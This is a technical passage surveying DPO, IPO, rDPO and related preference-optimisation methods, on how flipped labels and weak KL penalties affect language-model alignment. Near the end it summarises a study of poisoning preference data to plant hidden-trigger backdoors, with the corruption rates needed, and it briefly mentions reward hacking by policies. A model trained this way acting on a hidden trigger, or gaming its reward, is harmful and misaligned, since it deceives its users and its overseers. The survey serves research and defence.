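Azar and colleagues propose replacing the logit with a bounded function. The simplest is the identity, $\Psi(q) = q$, which gives identity preference optimisation (IPO). Training then maximises the probability that the policy's answer is preferred to one from the dataset, minus the KL penalty. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty always has an effect.

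Write $h$ for the log-ratio margin, $\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c) - \ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)$, which is the reward margin divided by β. The IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The target of $1/(2\beta)$ comes from counting every pair in both orders. The pair counts as a win in one order, where the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$, and as a loss in the other, where the target is 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when $h$ is halfway between these targets.

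At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so training should raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's by a factor of about 150. With DPO, the factor has to reach 3.5 billion for just 90% confidence, and training keeps pushing it higher after that.

The table shows the optimal policies for the simplest case, in which A and B are the only answers and the reference model gives each a 50% chance. The same β doesn't set the same penalty strength in the two methods, so the values are best compared down each column.

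| β | Observed votes for A | Probability of A under DPO | Probability of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | over 99.99% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 80% | 53% | 51% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 51% |

When the votes are split, β controls both methods. When they are unanimous, it controls only IPO.

IPO still cannot detect wrong labels. As the unanimous rows show, if the single vote for A was a mistake, IPO at β = 0.1 gives the worse answer a probability of 99%. This error is finite, but for a user it is hardly better than DPO's. A larger β reduces the error, but IPO then learns less from the correct labels.

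*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO's single target amounts to a reward margin of 1/2 for every pair. This margin is too small for pairs with an obvious winner and too large for pairs that are nearly tied.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the common view that IPO is more robust to noisy labels because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. That is right about the target but misleading about the gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) lists IPO's gradient as

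$$2\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)$$

which grows in proportion to the distance from the target. DPO's weight can never exceed 1, however strongly the model disagrees with a label. Under IPO, the more the model disagrees, the harder the flipped pair pulls, while clean pairs that have reached their target don't pull at all. If the model treats all the pairs alike, the result is a compromise at $1-2\varepsilon$ times the target, or 60% of it when 20% of the labels are flipped.

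Azar and colleagues tested both losses on toy problems with no prompt and three possible answers. In the first, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all its probability on A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as β increased. They also report that DPO drives an answer's probability to zero if it never wins a comparison. They expect this to be common in real data, where there are many possible answers and few comparisons.

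Their other toy results are harder to interpret. One involves an answer that never wins, but the dataset they print for it compares only the other two answers, once in each direction. Neither loss depends on the third answer in that case, so this is probably a misprint, though the claim does follow from the DPO loss. In a test with four answers, they report that DPO favored an answer that beat a single rival 99% of the time over one that beat every rival 75% of the time. This is odd because, if all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the highest reward to the answer with the most wins overall, which is the one that beat every rival. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on these experiments, none of which involved a language model.

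### Does this happen in language models?

In the toy problems, the policy can set the probability of each answer almost independently. A language model uses the same parameters for every pair, so training on one pair changes its behaviour on the others. If the model can't distinguish flipped pairs from clean ones, their labels partly cancel out, as repeated labels on a single pair do. The margins grow without limit only if the model can distinguish the flipped pairs and memorise them. A large model can probably do this eventually, so the length of training matters.

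Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can curb the overfitting. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes DPO training runs on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, three each for GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2-7B. The researchers checked which answer in each training pair had the higher raw probability. Until the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop, DPO seldom reversed the order of a pair. It mostly widened the gap on pairs that the model already ranked in the labelled order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that point.

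This suggests that the model would still rank most flipped pairs correctly after ordinary training, provided it ranked them correctly at the start. The flipped pairs could still do damage by weakening what the model learns from other pairs. Experiments with flipped labels have measured this gradual loss of signal, which doesn't require infinite rewards.

Sasaki and Sato (2026) report in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* that the number of passes through the data matters a lot. While training two instruction-tuned models, they added up the gradient weight of each of 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and calculated the top tenth's share of the total. That share would be 10% if all pairs counted equally.

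| Passes through the data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 2 | 42% | 40% |
| 3 | 52% | 44% |

During the first pass, nearly all pairs have about the same influence, so a flipped pair has little more influence than average. By the end of the third pass, a tenth of the pairs account for about half the total weight. Sasaki and Sato explain this with a linear approximation of the model. If the approximation can fit every label, prolonged training settles on a direction that depends only on the pairs hardest to fit. They didn't examine whether those pairs had wrong labels. Flipped pairs are obvious candidates, but so are difficult pairs with correct labels.

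In Im and Li's flipped-label experiments, DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once the reward margin reaches 1, all lost accuracy in similar ways as the flip rate rose. If the missing limit caused most of the harm, IPO should have done visibly better than DPO. The accuracies were measured after two passes through the data, and similar results make sense early in training, when each loss still gives all pairs an equal push. The losses differ only once the margins have grown. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which included several of the researchers who proposed IPO, treats the three methods as members of one family. It finds that they offer similar trade-offs between performance and closeness to the reference model, though the best settings differ.

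Studies of noisy labels outside preference training give mixed evidence on whether stopping early is enough. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that five kinds of image classifier, trained on data that included cat and dog pictures with random labels, eventually memorised every random label. Their error on new pictures still stayed close to its lowest level, so memorising wrong labels is not always harmful. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning arithmetic memorised the wrong labels before the correct ones, since a wrong label can produce a larger gradient. Stopping early would then give little protection. Neither result carries over directly to DPO, but both are reasons to doubt any simple rule about when memorisation starts and how much it matters.

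The unlimited margin seems to be a serious risk for small datasets and long training runs, but a minor one for a single pass over a large dataset.

### How weak the KL penalty is in practice

A larger β did not help in the Google experiments, and the KL penalty can fail for reasons unrelated to infinite rewards. Neither DPO nor IPO keeps the policy near the reference model, and Jiang and colleagues offer a reason. Both losses depend only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If training divides both probabilities by a thousand, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has compared.

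This is compatible with the theory behind IPO. Azar and colleagues prove that their loss has a unique optimum if the dataset covers every answer the reference model could give, which no real dataset does. Their appendix gives an example where the dataset omits one answer and infinitely many policies are optimal.

Jiang and colleagues therefore designed Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO), which raises the chosen answer's share of the pair's total probability, $\pi(y_c)/(\pi(y_c)+\pi(y_r))$. This share cannot exceed 1. MPO also replaces the usual KL penalty with continued ordinary training on the examples from the fine-tuning stage. Its gradient weight is the chosen answer's share times the rejected answer's share, so the weight is small whenever the model strongly favors either answer, even if the label favors the other. If the model makes one answer $e^3$ (about 20) times as likely as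 the other, a flipped pair and a clean pair both get a weight of 0.045. In practice this weighting made learning slow, so they suggest starting with weights like DPO's and switching later.

They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on material for three benchmarks: HellaSwag, which tests choosing plausible continuations, and GSM8K and MATH, which test mathematics. They then trained it for one pass on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which has little to do with those benchmarks.

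| Benchmark (% correct) | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| MATH | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.0 |

DPO and IPO both declined on all three, and IPO's finite target did not consistently limit the decline. However, the comparison favors MPO, which keeps training on the material that taught the model these skills. The comparison also tests forgetting and involved no flipped labels, so it shows that the penalty is weak but not that this weakness lets the model fit wrong labels.

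IPO's limit on how far it fits the labels can also reduce the gains from training. In a separate run on a wider set of benchmarks, DPO raised the average score from 58.3 to 62.0, while IPO raised it only to 59.1. Jiang and colleagues kept the training settings the same throughout, so IPO might have done better with settings chosen for it.

Online training is another way to deal with the gaps, since it compares answers close to those the policy currently generates. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) develops an online version of IPO. Like online DPO, it needs a second model to judge the new answers.

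Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL divergence is the wrong penalty. They replace it with a mixture of the KL divergence and the χ² divergence. The χ² divergence averages the squared relative change in probability, so it penalizes large increases more heavily. Their method, χPO, changes DPO only by replacing $\log z$ in the loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

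If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to about $\exp(R/\beta)$, compared with only about $1 + R/\beta$ under the mixed penalty. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these factors are roughly 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four answers. In the version with ten preference pairs, the reference model gives a safe answer a probability of 50% and two rare answers, one excellent and one worthless, 5% each. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the fitted reward function may then swap their rewards. With the same mistaken rewards and β at about 0.22, the paper's formulas give the worthless answer a probability of 48% under DPO and about 15% under χPO.

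Another approach keeps the KL penalty and adds a second term that pulls the policy towards the reference model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a single preference pair and finds that this extra term avoids DPO's degenerate solutions. Huang and colleagues show that a version of this idea, DPO combined with ordinary fine-tuning, still fails on their four-answer example because some answers are missing from the data.

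χPO was designed for missing data, and its gentler penalty alone wouldn't contain a wrong label. If the fitted reward difference is infinite, $1 + R/\beta$ becomes infinite as well when that difference takes the place of $R$. The protection comes from another part of the method, which clips the reward margin in the loss at $2R$. Beyond that point, a larger margin no longer lowers the loss, so a flipped pair stops pulling. The developer has to choose $R$ in advance, and a label that is wrong can still move the policy as far as the clip allows.

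## Would a separate reward model suffer less from the same labels?

A separate reward model might suffer less, but the evidence is weak. The argument for this is that a reward model smooths out errors in the labels, whereas DPO loses that protection by training the policy on them directly. However, according to the best theory for corrupted labels, they harm both methods in much the same way. In a small experiment that trained both on data with the same share of flipped labels, plain DPO performed better.

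### Where the smoothing claim comes from

Azar and colleagues made a version of this argument in the paper that introduced IPO. Fitting a unanimous label requires an infinite reward difference, so a reward model trained on the same labels as DPO should have the same problem. They suggested that RLHF avoids this in practice because the reward model is "underfit". Its reward differences stay moderate, so the policy trained on them stays closer to the reference model.

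They present this as an observation and don't test it; they didn't train a reward model in any of their toy experiments. They cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, an early work on learning from human preferences, as evidence that regularising the reward function matters in practice. RLHF and DPO have the same optimum whenever a best-fitting reward function exists, so any advantage for RLHF must come from training that stops short of the optimum or from differences in how the two networks generalise.

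Even if a separate reward model does underfit, this would shrink the reward differences for correctly and wrongly labelled pairs alike. If they all shrink by the same factor, the effect on the optimal policy is the same as that of a larger β, because the reward and β appear in the formula for that policy only as the reward divided by β. DPO users can also raise β, but doing so did not reduce the harm from wrong labels in the Google experiment.

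A moderate reward difference can still produce an extreme policy. At β = 0.1, a difference of 3 is enough for the optimal policy to give the losing answer almost no probability, and an implicit reward margin of 3 has the same effect in DPO. A reward model would protect the policy from wrong labels only if it learned less from them than from correct ones.

### What could give a reward model an advantage

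A separate reward model would not obviously suffer less. It trains on the same pairs as DPO with the same logistic loss, and a flipped pair that contradicts what it has already learned also gets a large weight. Any advantage would have to come from the network itself, from how developers regularise it and decide when to stop training, or from the reinforcement learning stage, in which the policy writes new answers.

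A separate reward model's network is unlikely to protect it from wrong labels. The model is often the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer, so it has about as much capacity to memorise individual labels as the policy does. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that reward models trained on noisy preferences tend to memorise wrong patterns.

Still, reward models can rank answers well even when many labels are randomly flipped. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes tests on four preference datasets with reward models of different sizes. Their performance hardly changed until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped, but the flips made the models less overconfident. For UltraFeedback, the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 with 30% flipped.

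Randomly flipped labels can reduce confidence in the better answer without changing the ranking. If the true reward difference between two answers is 3, about 95% of clean labels favour the better one. With 30% of labels flipped at random, 68% still do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 68% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.76, so the better answer still ranks higher, but the margin is about a quarter of its original size.

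This is the best evidence for smoothing, but the calculation isn't specific to a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward minimises the same loss, and Im and Li found that its ranking accuracy also fell slowly at low flip rates. DPO looks worse in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), where its accuracy fell from 63.6% on the original labels to 55.2% with 40% flipped. But reward models also start to lose accuracy at a flip rate somewhere between 30 and 40%, and the two studies used different set-ups, so we can't tell from their numbers which method is more robust.

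Some reinforcement learning algorithms also cancel the effect of lower confidence. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. As *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If label noise shrinks all the reward differences to a quarter of their size, the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Dividing by it restores the original scale, so an underfitted reward model does not make the policy more cautious.

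Both methods can use regularisation and early stopping. If reward models benefit more from them, that may only reflect how developers usually train reward models. RLHF does have one practical advantage: it trains the reward model and the policy in separate stages, so a developer can stop each separately. The developer can stop training the reward model when its accuracy on held-out pairs stops improving, then train the policy for as long as necessary. DPO learns the preferences and trains the policy in a single run, so the model may start fitting wrong labels before its writing is at its best.

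The reinforcement learning stage is the most plausible source of an advantage. If a reward model has memorised a wrong label, it may give a high score to one particular bad answer. The policy will almost never write that exact answer during training, so the mistake does little harm unless the reward model also overrates similar answers. In DPO, the bad answer is a training example, and each update on it directly favours it over the better answer. RLHF could therefore filter out errors that the reward model has memorised but not generalised. This is consistent with the proof that both methods have the same optimum. At that exact optimum, the RLHF policy would also favour the overrated answer, however rare it was, but real training doesn't sample answers thoroughly enough to find it.

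The filter can't stop errors that do generalise. If annotators often mistake length for quality, the reward model will learn to overrate long answers, including new ones. Reinforcement learning may then make the problem worse, since it trains the policy to produce whatever scores highly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes this as a way noisy labels lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its scores without writing better answers.

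Some indirect evidence suggests that a trained model can identify wrong labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers used a model to check human labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and in a set of Reddit summaries. They reversed every label that conflicted with the model's output, which was 25% of the first set and 20% of the second. DPO improved on the fine-tuned starting model more with the revised labels than with the original ones, so the reversals apparently corrected more mistakes than they introduced. But the model may have relied on information it didn't learn from those labels. The test also shows only that DPO benefits from cleaner data, not that RLHF handles wrong labels better than DPO does.

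### Theory for corrupted labels

The closest theoretical comparison is by Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. They represent each answer by a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and assume the true reward is a weighted sum of them. They also assume the policy is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of the same features plus a constant for each prompt. In their analysis, an adversary can see all $n$ preference pairs and choose the labels on up to a fraction α of them.

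Under these assumptions, RLHF and DPO solve the same statistical problem. Each estimates a set of weights by logistic regression, using the difference between the two answers' features to predict which one wins. RLHF estimates the weights of the reward function. DPO estimates how far the policy's weights should move from those of the reference model, multiplied by β. When the only problem is corrupted labels, both methods lose at most an amount of true reward that grows in proportion to

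$$K\Big(\sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\Big)$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors. $K$ depends on the size of the rewards and on how well the data cover the possible answers. The second term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the first does not. More data can make up for random flips, but not for labels that an adversary has chosen after seeing the data.

The two methods differ in $K$. For RLHF, the data need to cover only the kinds of answers that a good policy would give. For DPO, they need to cover the answers of every policy that training could produce, which is often much harder. Zhou and colleagues get this advantage for RLHF by adding pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest reward still consistent with the data. Ordinary RLHF uses a single best estimate of the reward and has no such guarantee. The advantage therefore applies to a more cautious method than most developers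 use, and it comes from handling gaps in the data better rather than from handling wrong labels better. The results are also upper limits on the loss, so methods with similar limits can still perform differently.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods without any corruption. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with no extra flips. The reward is again a weighted sum of features and the policy is log-linear, but the two can have different numbers of features, $d_R$ for the reward and $d_P$ for the policy. Leaving out constants and the cost of the KL penalty, the losses of true reward are of the order of

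$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

If DPO and RLHF both have $d$ features, DPO has the smaller error once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, which is about 100 preference pairs per feature at β = 0.1. RLHF does better with fewer pairs than features, which Nika and colleagues consider the usual situation for large language models. This comparison holds β fixed, but the developer can instead set β in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ to balance the effect of the penalty against the error. DPO's error then also becomes proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which is the same rate as RLHF's except for the number of features.

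RLHF then does better if the reward is simpler than the policy. Nika and colleagues think this is most likely in tasks with many steps, where a simple goal may require complicated behaviour. It is less clear whether this applies to chatbots, where the reward model and the policy often use almost the same network. Still, judging an answer may be easier to learn than writing one, even for networks of the same size.

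A reward model too simple to memorise wrong labels may also be too simple to represent what people want. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the available features, RLHF's bound includes an extra error term that more data can't remove. DPO's bound has a similar term, but the developer can shrink it by lowering β as the dataset grows.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims a clear advantage for RLHF. It considers the case where a share γ of the labels is replaced by coin tosses, which is equivalent to a flip rate of γ/2. It states that DPO's loss of reward is at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ². Ignoring constants, at γ = 0.08 this gives 0.08 for DPO and about 0.006 for RLHF. The result requires a reward model whose width grows in proportion to $n/\gamma$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. With 10,000 pairs and γ = 0.08, the width would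 have to be 125,000 times some constant.

The argument is hard to accept because a reward model trained with the usual logistic loss would end up with the same rewards as DPO, which, according to the paper, match the corrupted label frequencies. Extra capacity would only help the reward model match those frequencies more closely, and it could not distinguish the random labels from the rest. The paper also notes that its result does not mean RLHF is better in every case, and that other sources of error may matter more when γ is below about 0.02. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) takes the more common theoretical view that corrupted preferences harm both standard RLHF and DPO.

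### Direct comparisons

Few experiments train models with both DPO and RLHF on the same wrong labels. Recent studies of noisy labels mostly compare DPO with other methods that skip the reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), for example, reports that DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, were the most sensitive of the direct methods tested, but this result doesn't show how sensitive RLHF is. The 2026 experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues focus on improving DPO.

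Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, made the most direct comparison between DPO and a separate reward model. They trained GPT-2 Large to complete IMDb film reviews positively from their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, from 0 to 1. They kept only pairs with a clear winner, used 10,000 of them for training, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. The DPO policy and the reward model each trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data. They then used PPO to train a policy on the reward model's scores.

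They also tested two losses designed for noisy labels. The conservative loss treats every label as only probably right, and the other corrects for the known flip rate. The table shows the average true reward of the finished policies.

| Training labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| No flips, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
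| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With the ordinary loss, DPO did better than PPO. The spread of the scores suggests that nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1, so about 12% of the DPO policy's reviews were negative, compared with about 22% for PPO. The corrected loss raised RLHF's average score from 0.78 to 0.94. If reward models smoothed out random flips on their own, PPO should have beaten DPO with the ordinary loss, and the correction should have made little difference to RLHF. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models were sensitive to noisy preferences and that the conservative loss improved RLHF.

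The gap between 0.88 and 0.78 is not strong evidence that DPO is more robust, though. DPO's average reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from 600 steps onwards. If the researchers had stopped at 400 steps, PPO would have looked better. The reported spread is across reviews, not repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on chance. The task was also very easy with clean labels, the model was small even for 2024, and the 40% error rate is higher than most real datasets seem to have.

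RLHF appears to have a much clearer advantage when labels are corrupted deliberately. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, studied attacks that make a model behave harmfully when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. They report that corrupting 0.5% of the preference data was enough for the attack to work on DPO, while methods based on PPO required at least 4%. They tested DPO on three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

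That eightfold difference compares attacks made under different conditions. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO figure from an earlier study and did not rerun the experiment. Their DPO figure applies only when the attacker selects the pairs with the most influence on training. When they chose the pairs at random, the attack on DPO also needed about 4 to 5%. The earlier study had tried selecting pairs for PPO too, without making the attack more efficient, but it used a different selection rule. DPO may make influential pairs easier to find, or the rule used for PPO may have been worse.

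More passes through the data made the attack on DPO more effective, and the same was true of PPO in the earlier study, so early stopping should help both methods. Attacks without a trigger were much harder. Even with selected pairs, corrupting 25% of the data had about the same effect as corrupting 50% at random. Annotators don't choose their mistakes for maximum influence, so the results for randomly chosen pairs are the better guide to ordinary labelling errors. In those results, DPO and PPO look about equally vulnerable.

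## What can be done about wrong labels, accidental or deliberate?

Developers can correct the loss function for the expected share of wrong labels, give doubtful pairs less weight, relabel them, or drop the pairs that an attacker could exploit most. Each remedy beats plain DPO in tests by the team that proposed it. When other teams have tested a remedy, the gain has often been smaller, and sometimes the remedy has done worse than plain DPO.

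### Correcting the loss

The DPO loss on a pair with reward margin $m$ is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. If the label were reversed, the loss would be $\ell(-m)$. The two best-known corrections combine these two losses using an assumed flip rate ε.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, takes a weighted average of the two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

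Machine-learning researchers call this label smoothing. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed, subtracts the reversed term and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 20%, cDPO weights the two terms 0.8 and 0.2, and rDPO weights them 1.33 and −0.33. The difference is easier to see with the identity $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, which turns the losses into

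$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

cDPO and rDPO both correct for wrong labels by adding a term to the ordinary DPO loss, but cDPO's term penalizes large margins while rDPO's favors them.

With cDPO at ε = 0.2, a pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-m) - 0.2$. It reaches zero at a margin of log 4, about 1.39, where the model's implied probability that the label is right is 80%. Beyond that point, the gradient reduces the margin. Like IPO, cDPO therefore has a finite target, but that target still allows a large change in the model. At β = 0.1, a margin of log 4 means training has multiplied the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about a million. The target is also the same for a flipped pair, so a model that fits each pair individually will end up assigning an 80% probability to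 the wrong preference.

cDPO also doesn't undo the effect of flips on average. If many people label the same pair and 20% of the labels are flipped, plain DPO already settles at a margin of log 4. Smoothing those labels lowers the effective share for the better answer, A, from 80% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the margin to about 0.75.

rDPO does undo the flips on average. If a pair's true label favours A, the expected rDPO loss over random flips is exactly the DPO loss on the true label. The next table shows how this works for a group of similar pairs, 20% of them flipped, on which the model already favours the better answer by a margin of 3. A negative weight means that a pair pushes against its own label.

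| Loss | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Average push towards the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.05 | none | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| cDPO | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 1.29 | 0.05 |

rDPO's average push matches that of clean data, but only because the clean pairs' extra weight outvotes the flipped pairs' extra weight. Any one flipped pair does more damage than under DPO. Its weight at ε = 0.2 never falls below 0.33, and its loss has no lower limit. If a model can fit such a pair separately from the others, the wrong margin grows in proportion to training time under plain gradient descent, instead of with its logarithm as in DPO. rDPO therefore needs the model to treat similar pairs alike. It offers no protection against memorising a label that appears only once.

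Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on rDPO's error for log-linear policies with $d$ features. If the $n$ preference pairs cover the features well, the distance between the learned weights and the best ones is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that can occur. Compared with DPO on clean labels, flips multiply this limit by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10%, 1.67 at 20% and 5 at 40%. The number of pairs needed to cancel the increase grows with the square of this factor, as in Im and Li's theorem. For neural networks the paper's limit contains a further term that more data doesn't remove.

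The proof assumes that the developer knows ε, and guessing too high is risky. If 80% of people prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped, 74% of labels favour A. With ε set to 10%, rDPO recovers the true 80%. With ε set to 20%, it learns 90%, and with ε set to 30%, it has no finite optimum, even if the pair has thousands of labels.

In the film-review experiment, where rDPO kept an average reward of 0.99 despite 40% flipped labels, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also tested two losses with finite targets. IPO finished at 0.82 and SLiC at 0.90, compared with 0.88 for DPO. They also compared methods on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, without flipping any labels. With Llama 2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51% over the starting policy's, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. They tried four values of ε for rDPO,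 found that 0.1 gave the best ranking accuracy on test data, and used the same value for cDPO. This gave rDPO a small advantage, since cDPO might have done better with a value tuned for it.

### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

A fixed ε changes every pair's loss in the same way, whereas reweighting methods use the policy's current margins to estimate which labels are reliable and weight the pairs accordingly.

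Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), the method that *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* introduces, replaces the average of the pair losses with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\log \sigma(m)}{\beta'}\Big)\Big]$$

This multiplies each pair's DPO weight by a factor proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, so a pair counts for less when the policy's ranking conflicts with its label. The constant β′ controls the size of this reduction. A very large β′ gives ordinary DPO, and the paper describes 0.5 as cautious and 2 as risk-tolerant. At β′ = 1, a flipped pair with a margin of −3 and a clean pair with a margin of 3 have equal weight. In the table's example, clean pairs are the majority, so the average push at this setting is about 0.04 in the right direction.

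The objective uses the reweighting of the data, within a set distance of the original, that makes the labels most plausible under the current policy. This is closer to the opposite of the worst-case protection that the name suggests. It helps when the policy is mostly right, but a correct label that the policy has yet to learn is also implausible under it, and is down-weighted just as a wrong one would be.

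ROPO, a 2025 method, alternates between training the policy and filtering suspect pairs out of the data. Its loss is more tolerant of wrong labels because it suppresses the gradients of pairs on which the policy is very uncertain.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small second network to choose the weights. They start from the result that, with the right weights, DPO on noisy labels has exactly the same optimum as DPO on clean labels. For example, if 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, 74% of labels favour A. Counting each label for A about 3.2 times as much as each label for B restores the odds from 74 to 26 to the original 9 to 1. They prove that an ideal training procedure would find such weights if it could check the policy against clean labels.

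Developers usually lack clean labels, so the practical method (PACMR-DPO) checks the policy's rankings for consistency instead. The weighting network takes a pair's reward margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards, and outputs a weight. The policy takes a trial training step with these weights. It then ranks a sample of answer pairs twice, first with the original prompts and then with the prompts translated into Chinese and back. For pairs that the policy ranks with at least 60% confidence the first time, the training adjusts the weighting network so that the second ranking matches the first. The policy then takes its real training step with weights from the adjusted network.

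The proof doesn't cover this substitute. A policy that always favours the longer answer will rank the pair the same way after the prompt has been translated into Chinese and back, so a shared bias can pass the check. When labels are flipped at random, however, the method does tend to give clean pairs more weight. On Reddit summaries with 20% of the labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for clean pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. The gap narrowed as flips became more common, and on Helpful and Harmless dialogues with 40% flipped it almost disappeared (0.52 against 0.50).

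Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B with each method for one pass through the training data, then had GPT-5.1 compare each method's answers to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO. The table shows each method's win rate against DPO, with ties counted as half a win.

| Data and flip rate | cDPO | IPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | PACMR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 39% | 29% | 66% | 72% | 74% |
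| Summaries, 30% | 38% | 36% | 71% | 76% | 76% |
| Summaries, 40% | 43% | 43% | 71% | 68% | 75% |
| Dialogues, 20% | 40% | 33% | 63% | 70% | 72% |
| Dialogues, 30% | 40% | 38% | 66% | 72% | 80% |
| Dialogues, 40% | 45% | 44% | 61% | 62% | 62% |

Sampling error is about 1.5 points on each figure, so the new method and Dr. DPO are too close to tell apart in most rows. The difference is clear only for dialogues with 30% flips and summaries with 40% flips. A much simpler version, which uses $\sigma(m)$ as the weight, did as well as the trained network in two of the six settings. This version is nearly the same as Dr. DPO at β′ = 1. Raising the confidence threshold from 60% to 70% lowered the win rate on summaries with 20% flips from 74% to 67%.

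Qu and colleagues also tried training the weighting network on a sample with clean labels. On summaries, this did better when 40% of labels were flipped (76% against 75%) and worse when 20% were (71% against 74%). Results in the other settings were about the same. They suggest that a small clean sample may not represent the whole dataset. A developer who pays experts to check labels should therefore draw the pairs at random, not just pick easy ones.

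### Relabelling pairs during training

A flipped pair still contains information, since its correct label is the reverse of the recorded one. Cho and colleagues try to recover that information with PLC-DPO, which classifies each pair as clean, flipped or tied every time it comes up in training.

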